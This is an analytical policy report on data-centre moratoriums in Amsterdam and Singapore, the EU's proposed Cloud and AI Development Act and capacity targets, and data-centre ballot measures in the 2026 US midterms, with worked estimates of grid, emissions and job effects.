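On 11 July 2019, though some later accounts say June, the councils of Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer, which includes Schiphol airport, voted to halt new data centres for a year. The sector had been growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Data centres used about 18 per cent of Haarlemmermeer's electricity, and its zoning plans let companies build them on business parks with hardly any conditions. A regional study by Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) found very little electricity available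 for more data centres.

The halt did not stop construction. Dutch Data Center Association's *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* (2019), a statement by the trade body, told the industry that it would not affect projects that were under way or waiting for a permit in Amsterdam. National figures in the city's policy show that companies kept building. About 71 per cent of this space is in the Amsterdam region:

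| Year | Total floor area (m²) | Floor area for servers (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 506,000 | 267,000 |
| 2019 | 571,000 | 328,000 |
| 2020 | 650,000 | 353,000 |
| 2021 | 713,000 | 369,000 |
| 2022 | 762,000 | 377,000 |
| 2023 | 792,000 | 386,000 |

Total floor area grew by 79,000 square metres in 2020, more than in any other year in the table, probably because developers were finishing buildings approved earlier. Space for servers grew much more slowly after 2019. The halt may have contributed, but so may the pandemic and the shortage of grid capacity.

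The two municipalities had hoped to finish the new rules by December 2019, but half a year into the halt a spokesperson told Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, that they needed more time. Amsterdam published its draft in July 2020. Computable (2020) reported that the city did not dare to stop construction altogether, because months of home working and video calls had shown how much people depended on the internet.

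Data Center Dynamics (2020) sets out the proposed terms:

- New data centres could go only in four designated areas in each municipality.
- Their grid connections could grow by 670 MVA in Amsterdam and 750 MVA in Haarlemmermeer by 2030.
- They had to have a power usage effectiveness of 1.2.
- Data centres under 5 MVA outside those areas were exempt from the limits.

Haarlemmermeer's draft zoning plan allowed only 550 MVA, probably because it left out one of the four areas, Schiphol Trade Park, which had a separate procedure.

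These limits were generous. The grid capacity that Amsterdam's data centres had contracted from Liander, the local operator, rose from 60 MW in 2010 to 150 MW in 2024:

(150 − 60) ÷ 14 years = about 6 MW a year.

The 2020 policy allowed 67 MVA a year, roughly ten times as much. Liander's figures probably leave out data centres connected directly to the national high-voltage network, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, the gap helps explain why the trade body, the Dutch Data Center Association, welcomed the plans. In the association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area* (2020), its director, Stijn Grove, is "positive about the growth path in both proposals".

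Amsterdam's one-year halt ended in July 2020, but the council did not adopt its new policy until December. In between, the city issued the building permit for Microsoft's towers. The new policy would probably have allowed them anyway, since the port was one of the four designated areas.

The first building permit on Haarlemmermeer's list of capacity granted under the new policy dates from March 2022, two years and eight months after the halt began. By January 2025 the municipality had approved 277.5 MVA and was considering applications for another 396.3 MVA, according to Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Beschikbare ontwikkelruimte voor datacenters* (2025). The total, about 674 MVA, was more than the draft zoning plan would have allowed by 2030.

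It is harder to tell whether projects moved elsewhere, because nobody seems to have counted those that did. The trade body pointed out in 2019 that nearby towns such as Almere and Haarlem were unaffected. In 2021 Amstelveen, which borders both municipalities, decided not to cooperate with data centres on its land (Gemeente Amstelveen (2021)). The province limited new data centres to three municipalities in 2022, and the national hyperscale rule began the same year. Other authorities may have acted partly because they feared that projects would come to them.

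Amsterdam later introduced a much stricter halt. The council took another preparatory decision in November 2023, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Kennisgeving Voorbereidingsbesluit datacenters* (2023). The accompanying draft, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023), cut the growth limit from 670 to about 350 MVA, just enough for projects already under way. The city had more than 450 zoning plans, some of which might still give landowners the right to build a data centre, so it prepared a single plan to override them all.

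Gemeente Amsterdam's *Gewijzigde vaststelling paraplubestemmingsplan Datacenters Amsterdam* (2025) announced the final version of the city's zoning plan for data centres in June 2025. The rule is now "no, unless". In the four designated areas, only developers who had applied or begun talks with the city before 28 December 2023 are still eligible for a permit. Computable reports that the city's executive wants to allow no new data centres until after 2035. This is close to what the coalition wants, but it still exempts the older projects. The Equinix expansion that drew more than 400 objections in 2026 dates from 2019 or 2020.

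### Singapore, 2019–2022

Turki writes that Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with conditions that made approval more selective. The city-state is small and imports nearly all its fuel, and data centres were using about 7 per cent of its electricity.

It resumed with a competition in which the government offered a small amount of capacity and chose the best proposals, rather than handling applications in the order they arrived. Applicants had to achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower. In 2023 the government provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four applicants, only slightly more than Microsoft has rented on the Plimsollweg.

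Some of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore. Johor had very few data centres in 2019 and became one of the largest markets in South-East Asia within about five years. Its cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, so the pause did not cause all of the growth. But Malaysia burns much more coal than Singapore, which runs mostly on natural gas, so each megawatt-hour used in Johor causes more emissions.

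Singapore got much stricter terms than Amsterdam did in 2020, perhaps because it made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. But Singapore could not control what happened across its border, and a European halt would have the same weakness.

### Time for rules, or lost investment

Developers can apply faster than planners can change a zoning plan, so a halt gives authorities time to write rules. This was Haarlemmermeer's reason for its halt in 2019. Without a pause, companies that hear about stricter rules can rush to apply under the old ones.

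Waiting may also save money. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society, who thinks Europe needs data centres, told Turki it was good that Germany and Europe "did not needlessly sink capital into early mistakes".

The industry answers that a halt drives investors away. In 2019 the Dutch trade body called the measure sudden and counterproductive, and it has since warned that companies will leave and Amsterdam will become less important as an international hub. Its European counterpart, EUDCA, commissioned *State of European Data Centres 2025* (2025), a report on the sector's economic effects. According to MSP Channel's *EUDCA research affirms data centres' digital importance*, the report estimates that colocation data centres alone contribute €30 billion to GDP. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the EU's output, and it comes from existing data centres, which could stay open during a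 halt.

The applications in Haarlemmermeer suggest that a short pause does little lasting damage to investment, but that pause had an end date. A company can wait a year, especially since permits for a data centre in Europe often take more than 48 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that wants special zones with faster permits. If the halt lasts until the public has decided, companies cannot plan for its end, and many would probably build elsewhere.

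### Relief for the grid, or dirtier power elsewhere

The case for a halt is strongest where the grid is full. In Amsterdam, the national grid operator TenneT expects to offer no new large connections until about 2032. The city calculates that limiting data centres could avoid the need for three substations, freeing about 21,000 square metres of land for uses such as housing.

Data centres can also hinder efforts to cut emissions elsewhere. Thorne and colleagues write that the growth of data centres in Marseille has delayed plans to supply the port and its ferries with electricity. In the Savanta survey of October 2025, 54 per cent of respondents agreed that industries switching to electricity to cut their emissions should get priority (Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025)).

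The usual objection to a moratorium is that data centres will go elsewhere. Haarlemmermeer predicted in 2020 that they would move abroad if the region met none of the demand. Campaigners worry about this too. AI Now Institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, a guide to stopping data centres in the United States, warns that local restrictions can push projects into neighbouring communities.

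This is a reason for campaigners to seek a halt across Europe, which would at least stop projects from moving between European countries. Companies could still build outside Europe. The effect on emissions depends on where the projects go. Moving a data centre from Ireland to Sweden will probably lower its emissions, while moving one from Europe to a country with many coal plants will raise them.

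Thorne and colleagues cite an estimate by Beyond Fossil Fuels that Europe's data centres could cause a surge of 121 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over six years. They compare this with the emissions of all the gas plants in Italy, Germany and Britain in 2024, but that sets six years of data centres against one year of gas plants. Per year it comes to

121 million tonnes ÷ 6 = about 20 million tonnes,

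or less than 1 per cent of the EU's emissions. A halt would avoid only part of this, because approved projects would go ahead and some of the others would cause emissions abroad.

### Jobs

Data centres employ few people for the amount of power they use. In Ireland there are about two direct jobs per megawatt. The Dutch figures point the same way. Buck Consultants International and CE Delft, whose results Gemeente Haarlemmermeer quotes, counted 2,400 data centre jobs in the Amsterdam region, or 3 per cent of its jobs in information technology. They expected another 1,300 within five years. The municipality's policy also cites a forecast that demand in the region would reach 2,500 MVA by 2030, or about 1,250 MVA in five years if growth was steady:

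1,300 jobs ÷ 1,250 MVA = about 1 job per MVA.

The consultants also looked for signs that data centres attract other technology companies to an area and found no strong link. They thought data centres mainly benefited the digital economy of the whole country. The places that give up land and power for data centres therefore gain little more from them than other places do.

Another consultancy, Stratix, estimated that the industry supports 5,000 to 7,000 jobs in Haarlemmermeer alone, at least twice the other study's figure for the entire region. Stratix included related work such as construction, security and equipment supply, which probably explains most of the difference.

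Construction work is the industry's best argument on jobs in both the Netherlands and Ireland, because a halt would end it first. Campaigners can reply that most of the work would only be postponed if construction resumed, but builders cannot go years without pay. A halt would do less harm where builders could switch to housing, which is in short supply in both Dublin and Amsterdam.

Data centres also pay tax, but so would other businesses on the same land. In 2020 BRO estimated that data centres in Haarlemmermeer would probably need 110 hectares by 2030, but only about 33 were available. Without limits, data centres could have taken space from companies that employ many more people per hectare. This argument is weaker in a place like Muhos, which has plenty of land and few other investors.

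### American companies, or computing abroad

Many campaigners argue that new data centres will make Europe more dependent on American technology. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, argues in *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that large American companies and investors will profit most from the EU's plans. Microsoft is the only tenant of the British-built towers on the Plimsollweg, which supports this view.

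Thorne and colleagues also write that Europe spends €264 billion a year on cloud computing from three American companies. This can't be right, because the three earned roughly that much from cloud services worldwide in 2025. The figure probably covers European spending on all American software and cloud services, which would still be a heavy dependence.

The industry sees a halt as the greater risk to independence. René Olde Olthof, a director of the data centre company Global Switch, told the newspaper Het Parool that Amsterdam was burying its head in the sand and destroying the industry that could make Europe independent of America. If Europe lacks computing capacity, its companies and public services will have to use data centres abroad, where another government could cut off access.

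A data centre in Europe does not make Europe independent if an American company runs everything inside it. European law still applies to the building, and a government could in theory seize it, but the company would control the software and decide who can use it.

A halt would not solve this problem either, because it would leave American companies with their existing sites and stop European competitors from building new ones. If BRO is right about the Services Directive, a council could not exempt companies just because they are European. Governments could do more by buying cloud services from European providers or by reserving capacity for them in new data centres.

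### Conditions instead of a halt

Governments could get much of what the campaigners want by attaching conditions to permits. Some campaigns ask for both conditions and a moratorium. WeMove Europe's petition to the EU institutions, *Run EU data centres on 100% renewables!* (2026), asks for strict conditions and for no new data centres until they are compatible with climate goals.

The petition calls for new data centres to meet all their demand with new, local and additional renewable energy. This goes well beyond Ireland's 80 per cent rule, which allows generation anywhere in the country. The demand would probably be popular, since 76 per cent of respondents in the Savanta survey wanted renewable power for new data centres. Ireland measures its 80 per cent over a year. If the petition's rule applied hour by hour, a developer would need large batteries or another clean source, which few projects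 could afford today. A strict "local" rule could effectively ban new data centres near big cities.

**Flexible demand.** *From Gridlock to Grid Asset* (2025), published by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, argues that data centres can also help make better use of energy and infrastructure. When demand is highest, an operator can run on batteries for an hour or two or postpone work that is not urgent, such as training an AI model, though not payments or hospital systems. Since the grid has to cope with the busiest hours, even a short reduction can make room for other customers.

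Amsterdam shows how much room there might be. In 2024 its data centres had contracted 150 MW from Liander, but their highest recorded use came to only about 100 MW. At about 2 kW per flat, the rough figure used for London, the remaining 50 MW would be enough for

50,000 kW ÷ 2 kW = 25,000 flats.

That is close to the 30,000 homes that the city says the grid shortage could delay. The real gain would be smaller, because operators keep some capacity for growth and emergencies, and Liander may already be counting on them not to use it all. The spare capacity may also be in the wrong part of the city. Still, shared or flexible contracts could help some homes sooner than a halt on new data centres, which would not release any capacity already under contract.

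**Heat reuse.** Amsterdam's 2023 draft required data centres to give their waste heat to a heating company on request, at the temperature the company wanted. If no one asked, they had to design the building so that pipes could be added later. Heat reuse works best in dense cities with heat networks. The Dutch trade body complained in 2019 that almost all the difficult heat projects were waiting for the government, so a duty on data centres alone may achieve little. Heat reuse also doesn't reduce data centres' demand on the grid, because the servers use as much electricity as before.

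The environmental group ECOS (2025) wants authorities to make full use of existing data centres before approving new ones. Max Schulze of Leitmotiv says that only about 30 per cent of Dutch capacity is in use, even less than his figure for Germany. Amsterdam's data centres, however, used about two-thirds of their contracted power at their peak. The two figures may not be comparable, because Schulze's may be an average, which would be lower than a peak. Idle capacity also cannot always replace a new data centre, because a hall built for ordinary servers may lack the power or cooling for AI chips. The idea is sensible, but authorities would need reliable figures for each site.

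**Public reporting.** An EU confidentiality clause keeps the environmental impact of individual data centres secret. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause unlawful and asked the Commission to scrap it (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). In the Savanta survey, 85 per cent of respondents wanted data centres to disclose their environmental impacts and 83 per cent wanted them to disclose their energy use, according to the Green Web Foundation.

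Reporting saves no water or electricity by itself, but it is cheap, could start at once, and could cover data centres that are already running, which a halt on new projects would not affect. Without it, nobody could properly answer Thorne and colleagues' question of how much additional capacity Europe needs, and a government that had imposed a moratorium would have little evidence for deciding when to end it.

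## The European Union's plans for more AI computing capacity

The European Commission wants the Union to have at least three times its present data-centre capacity. It set this goal in the AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025, with a deadline five to seven years away, and on 3 June 2026 it proposed a law to help meet it. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the staff study behind the proposal, puts the Union's capacity at about 12.4 GW in 2025. Tripling it would add

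12.4 GW × 2 = 24.8 GW,

or about 320 projects the size of Microsoft's 78 MW towers in Amsterdam.

The study estimates that supply is already almost 3 GW short of demand. It cites a record-low vacancy rate of 7.4 per cent in Europe's top markets and a 51 per cent rise since 2022 in asking prices for 100-kilowatt leases. These figures are compatible with Max Schulze's estimate that most existing capacity is idle, because the vacancy rate measures unrented space, not how much power tenants use. The draft law includes one modest step towards better use of existing sites, a scheme for public bodies to share spare capacity.

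Capacity will grow a great deal even if the law fails. The study expects 46.3 GW by 2036 without it, and 65.9 GW with the faster permits that the Commission prefers:

46.3 GW ÷ 12.4 GW = 3.7 times the 2025 level,

65.9 GW ÷ 12.4 GW = 5.3 times the 2025 level.

If capacity grows steadily, it will reach three times the 2025 level in about 2032 with the law and about 2034 without it, so campaigners would delay the tripling by roughly two years if they defeated the law.

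### What the draft law would change

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would oblige every member state where companies are adding data-centre capacity to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone". Governments would have six months from the law's entry into force. They would have to consider the local grid, environmental effects, possible users of waste heat and the advantages of building on previously developed land. In each zone:

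- The authorities would assess the area in advance and issue a baseline permit covering the permits that data centres there commonly need.
- A developer would need further permits only for matters specific to its own installation, and the procedure could take no more than 12 months from a complete application.
- A single office would help the developer with all the authorisations.
- Data centres would count as strategic projects, which would give them faster environmental assessments under a separate proposed regulation.

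Elsewhere, operators should be able to get all their permits in less than 18 months by 2030, according to Arthur Cox. Permits now often take more than 48 months.

The biggest change for residents would be when they can object. The main environmental and planning assessments would cover the whole zone, perhaps years before anyone knew which company would build there. In Amsterdam, hardly anyone noticed the plans for Microsoft's second tower even when the notice named the site and the project. The single office could also inform the public, but residents could hardly treat it as a neutral source, because the draft says this task has "the aim of increasing public acceptance of the data centre project".

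The zones may achieve little where the grid is full, because the baseline permit does not cover the grid connection. Connecting takes 7 to 10 years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, according to the European Commission's impact assessment, so even a developer with a quick building permit could wait until the mid-2030s for power. In Italy and Spain the wait is 3 to 5 years, so the law would probably speed up construction more in places such as Lombardy and Aragon, where local opposition is already growing. This fits the Commission's wish to spread data centres more evenly, as Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland have 65 per cent of the Union's capacity.

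The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the law. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) wrote on 9 November that they were still negotiating it. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing updated on 18 November, lists it as legislation in progress. In the summer the EESC, an advisory committee of employers, trade unions and other groups, was still drafting its opinion. The Commission based the proposal on the treaty articles for the internal market and industry, so no single government can veto it. A Europe-wide moratorium, by contrast, would probably need unanimity.

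### Seven gigafactories and €500 billion

National leaders discussed AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, six days after the march there. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) calls it their first in-depth discussion of the subject. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, said Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories and expected to mobilise around €30 billion for them. She said Europe's broader technological sovereignty would require €500 billion or more in investment, and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting.

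The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has yet committed the money. It would pay for, among other things, more computing power and European AI models that can compete with the best. trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reports that von der Leyen wants to raise it from private investors and the Union's next long-term budget. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said this budget would play a decisive role.

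The gigafactories were a more definite plan, but they were not going smoothly either. The 2025 action plan proposed up to five, for about €20 billion. In July 2026, ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the Union planned to invest €10 billion, so the other €20 billion would presumably have to come from companies and national governments. On the day of the meeting, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the plan was stalling.

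They would also be a small part of the expansion. The action plan describes a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. With cooling and other equipment, these might draw roughly 150 MW, which gives

7 × 150 MW = 1,050 MW,

or about 4 per cent of the 24.8 GW needed for the tripling. Private companies would build nearly all the rest. The accounting firm PwC, which ABC News cites, forecasts that data centres in Europe will attract $5.6 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2050. That averages $224 billion a year, so the €30 billion for the gigafactories equals less than two months of it. Most of the construction that the protesters oppose is therefore private, and the Union's main contribution would be to speed it up.

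On 30 November the Commission received a further proposal, a blueprint for closing the AI gap with the United States and China (NewsIreland.EU, *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech*, 2026). The Union's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

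The envoy most likely means computing power for AI, of which Europe has a much smaller share than it has of data-centre capacity overall. A megawatt of ordinary servers does far less AI work than a megawatt of new AI chips. According to the impact assessment, the Union already has 20 per cent of the world's installed data-centre capacity, compared with 42 per cent for the United States, so the envoy's words, taken literally, would describe a step backwards.

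To gain share, Europe would have to build faster than its competitors while paying more for power. The impact assessment gives an average industrial price of 19 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Union, 9 cents in the United States and 8 in China. For a 100 MW data centre at full load, the difference would be

876 GWh × 19 cents = €166 million a year in the Union,

876 GWh × 9 cents = €79 million a year in the United States.

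Very large users can often negotiate lower prices. Finland, at 10 cents, is almost as cheap as America, while Ireland is the most expensive country in the comparison, at nearly 30 cents.

### The argument for sovereignty

The Commission's case for more capacity runs as follows:

1. Businesses and public services increasingly depend on cloud and AI services.
2. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.
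3. American law can force these companies to hand over data or to cut off a customer.
4. Europe has too few data centres, so its companies have to run critical work on foreign providers' infrastructure.
5. Europe therefore needs more data centres, and more European companies to provide the services that run in them.

Good evidence supports the third step. A Microsoft representative testified under oath to the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a service after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Dutch officials face a similar risk, because an American company plans to buy Solvinity, which runs part of the system that 16.5 million people use to identify themselves to the tax office and other public bodies.

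The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, investigators can demand data from an American provider wherever its servers are, so moving one of those servers from Virginia to Amsterdam does not protect its European users from such a demand. But the Commission's capacity target counts every commercial data centre on the Union's territory, whoever owns or rents it. In a footnote, the impact assessment itself distinguishes a shortage of computing capacity in Europe, counting foreign companies' capacity, from a shortage of European providers.

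Another argument in the assessment for local capacity is that distance delays a service's response. Data takes 10 to 15 milliseconds to travel from Poland to Frankfurt and back, and under 5 between western European cities. The delay can matter in high-speed trading or for controlling machines, but nobody would notice it in a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer.

### Who would get the new capacity

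The Commission's own figures support critics such as SOMO, who expect American companies to profit most from the expansion. Developers often lease new colocation space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because a big tenant gives them a quicker return. The European Commission's assessment expects these three to account for 65 per cent of the demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. If they took the same share of the extra capacity, they would get

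24.8 GW × 65 per cent = 16.1 GW,

which is more than all the capacity the Union has today. Everyone else, including every European cloud provider, would share the remaining 8.7 GW.

European providers could hardly take a much bigger share with their present budgets. OVHcloud, a French company and one of the best-known providers, invested €361 million in its 2025 financial year. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in one quarter of 2025. At that rate, it spent about as much every four days as OVHcloud invested in the year.

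The draft law addresses the dependence on American providers mainly through public purchasing. It would create four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Public bodies would have to buy services that meet at least the first level, which providers can certify for themselves. More sensitive work would require one of the three higher levels, which depend on an independent audit. Providers from outside the Union could qualify for the third level if the Commission approved their home country's laws. According to the European Parliament's briefing, several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the Union, call it discriminatory.

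These rules would reduce dependence more directly than new buildings, but they may affect only a small part of the market. Cloud and AI services made up 0.34 per cent of the public contract awards on the Union's tender portal in 2024. This is a share of contracts by number, so the share of spending could be larger.

The faster permits come with no such condition. Under the European Commission's draft, governments would have to allocate space in the acceleration zones on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", so they could not easily keep it for European companies. Microsoft could use a zone on the same terms as OVHcloud. The Commission could also designate individual data centres as strategic if they met two of five criteria. One criterion favours chips or servers designed or made in the Union, but none concerns the nationality of the owner or the tenant. The critics are therefore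 right about this part of the law, and linking the permits to the sovereignty levels would partly meet their objection.

### Four times as much electricity

The Commission estimates that the Union's data centres used 99,000 GWh of electricity in 2025, a little under 4 per cent of the total. Its forecasts for 2036 are much higher:

| | 2025 | 2036 without the law | 2036 with faster permits |
|---|---|---|---|
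| Capacity (GW) | 12.4 | 46.3 | 65.9 |
| Electricity use (GWh a year) | 99,000 | 314,000 | 408,000 |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

For another option, under which data centres would use 340,000 GWh, the European Commission's assessment gives a share of around 13 per cent of EU electricity generation. On the same basis, the faster permits would lead to

408,000 ÷ 340,000 × 13 per cent = 15.6 per cent.

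The share for the Union as a whole would be about two-thirds of the way to Ireland's present 23 per cent. It would be lower if electricity generation grew, as it should when more people drive electric cars and heat their homes with heat pumps.

The last column also relies on a big improvement in efficiency, which nothing in the draft law guarantees. If power usage effectiveness only improved to 1.23, as the Commission expects without the law, the data centres would use

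408,000 × 1.23 ÷ 1.12 = 448,000 GWh.

The extra 40,000 GWh is more than Ireland used in 2025, but the Commission's full package includes money for more efficient technology, which could reduce consumption.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the growth expected without the law as "not compatible with long-term climate neutrality goals", because demand would rise without any sustainability requirements. Yet the faster permits would add another 82 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2036. Emissions per gigawatt would fall, but capacity would grow so much that total emissions would rise. The summary acknowledges that more capacity means "increased resource use", which the Commission hopes new technology will address.

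Forecasts like these can be badly wrong. If the Commission's figure for 2025 is correct, consumption would have to grow by half in a single year to reach the level that the International Energy Agency forecast in 2024 for 2026. By April 2025 the agency was more cautious and expected consumption in Europe to rise by about 70 per cent between 2024 and 2030. The Commission's forecast without the law averages 11 per cent a year, which over six years comes to

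1.11⁶ = 1.87, or a rise of 87 per cent.

With the law, the rise would be nearly 120 per cent. The agency's estimate is more than a year and a half old, and demand for AI has grown quickly since, so the Commission's higher figures are not necessarily exaggerated.

Water is a much smaller problem at the scale of the whole Union. According to the assessment, the Union's data centres consumed an estimated 76 billion litres in 2025, or 0.04 per cent of all the fresh water taken from rivers, lakes and the ground, but they can still strain local supplies in a drought.

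### Rules that measure but do not limit

EU rules for data centres mostly require operators to publish or report information. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use, waste heat and renewable power to a European database every year. The Commission is using this data to develop a rating scheme. The headline of the Portuguese edition of Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) presented the scheme as the way to a greener expansion.

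Such a rating could influence customers and investors, but it would not stop anyone from running an inefficient data centre. The EU sets minimum efficiency standards for servers but has no limit on power usage effectiveness for whole buildings, though Germany has set its own. EU law does not require an environmental impact assessment just because a project is a data centre, but its backup generators can trigger one, as in Finland and Italy.

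It is unclear how many operators report properly. To estimate the Union's total capacity for the impact assessment, the Commission's consultants used a commercial directory, a survey and public information about hyperscale sites, probably because the official database was incomplete. The confidentiality clause that 35 members of the European Parliament challenged in May makes outside checks even harder.

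In the acceleration zones, any sustainability requirements would have to use the same indicators, but the draft law sets no minimum values. Two governments could measure water use the same way but allow very different amounts. A government eager for investment would have a reason to set weak requirements. The Commission says it wants to avoid this kind of race to the bottom.

### What Brussels and the industry have said

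ABC News's report on the protests includes a reply from Microsoft but none from the Commission or the European Parliament. According to Xinhua, the leaders at the Dublin meeting discussed AI's effects on society and will return to AI governance in February 2027, but its account does not mention the protests. It is unclear whether the Commission has directly answered the demand for a moratorium.

The European Commission had already set out its view of moratoriums in an assessment five months earlier. It attributes the halts in Dublin and Amsterdam to overloaded grids, and says the Dublin halt reportedly held up €8–10 billion of investment. In its view, crowding in the established hubs has slowed construction and diverted investment without spreading data centres sensibly across the Union. It also says that "community opposition and appeals" can further delay slow permit procedures. On this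 view, moratoriums are part of the problem that the law should solve.

The assessment argues that people will accept data centres more readily if local authorities have a bigger role, which is one of its reasons for letting member states choose the zones instead of Brussels. But residents had little part in preparing the proposal. The Commission received 436 responses to its public consultation in 2025 and held more than 100 meetings with companies, academics, think tanks and civil society groups. It also organised round tables with investors, the heads of European cloud companies and the American Chamber of Commerce. None of the events listed in the assessment were for people who live near data centres.

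EUDCA, the European data centre trade body, welcomed the acceleration zones in June. Its secretary general, Michael Winterson, said the proposal "reflects several of the key enabling conditions we have long advocated for", according to DCNN Magazine's *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. Campaigners could quote this as evidence of lobbying, though a trade body would welcome faster permits regardless of who proposed them.

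Members of the European Parliament share some of the protesters' concerns about American companies. On 11 November, days after the protests, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that they were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, but they want to do this by building more infrastructure.

Salvatore d'Ambrosio proposed a compromise in AI Policy Bulletin two days earlier, arguing that Europe's plans could fail if towns turned against them. He wants Parliament and the Council to amend the draft law to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. This could help the towns in Lombardy that are beside a neighbouring municipality's data centre but receive none of the fees. It would not address the concerns of protesters who object to AI itself.

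## The United States midterm elections and the European protests

On 3 November 2026, three days before activists broke into Microsoft's site in Amsterdam, Americans voted in midterm elections for Congress, most state governorships and many local offices. Democrats won control of Congress, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centres. The organisers of the European protests had fixed the date weeks before the American vote, so the protests cannot have been a response to it, but American campaigns could have influenced them in smaller ways.

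### What voters decided directly

The clearest results came from towns and counties that put data centres on the ballot. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 such measures for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters took the side against data centres in 40 of them:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, for example on large sites only | 12 | Passed |
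| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements in favour | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning and other steps towards particular projects | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra review of industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

Opponents of data centres prevailed on 40 of the 41 ballot measures. The exception was Harwood, where rejecting the review made building easier. Voters passed 27 measures restricting data centres and rejected 13 that favoured them, so *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) incorrectly states that voters passed 40 restrictions. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

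Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, according to Trapnell (2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan residents' movement, backed changes to the charters (local constitutions) of ten cities and villages, and voters approved all ten. One of its founders told Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) that at least five Ohio measures passed with about 70 per cent of the vote or more.

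In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than

- 50 acres (about 20 hectares) of land,
- 20 MW of electricity, or
- 500,000 gallons (about 1.9 million litres) of water a day.

A project needs a vote if it exceeds any of these limits. Microsoft's Amsterdam towers, which escape the Dutch hyperscale ban because of their small floor area, would need a vote because of their electricity use.

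These votes are better evidence of opinion on data centres than a race between two candidates, because the question was about little else. But most took place where people were already arguing about data centres, so the 40 to 1 result exaggerates how united the country is. Polls are a better guide to public opinion. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

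### Races between candidates

Data centres were a leading issue in a few of the best-known contests and one of several in many others. All the winners below are Democrats:

| Contest | Winner | Position or campaign | Role of data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | Annie Andrews | Attacked the Republican incumbent as "Data Center Darline" | Leading |
| Senate, Ohio | Sherrod Brown | Called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers" | Leading |
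| Senate, Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed | Supported a local moratorium and federal regulation | Leading, with living costs |
| Agriculture commissioner, Texas | Clayton Tucker | Promised to help communities fight projects | Leading, with water |
| Governor, Texas | Gina Hinojosa | Asked the sitting governor for a moratorium until the legislature could act | One of several |
| Senate, Texas | James Talarico | Wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centres | One of several |
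| Governor, Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Called for a pause in construction | One of several |
| Governor, Maine | Hannah Pingree | Called for a pause in construction | One of several |
| Governor, Wisconsin | David Crowley | First opposed a moratorium, then supported one | One of several |

In Georgia, voters also elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. Anger over data centres' effect on electricity bills helped Democrats win two of its five seats in special elections in 2025. They won a third in November, which gave them a majority. The new majority may affect data centres sooner than most of the Senate races, since the commission deals directly with the cost of supplying them with power.

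According to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the monitoring project Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions of data centres. Twelve of them supported bans or moratoriums. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats spent over three times as much on them as Republicans did.

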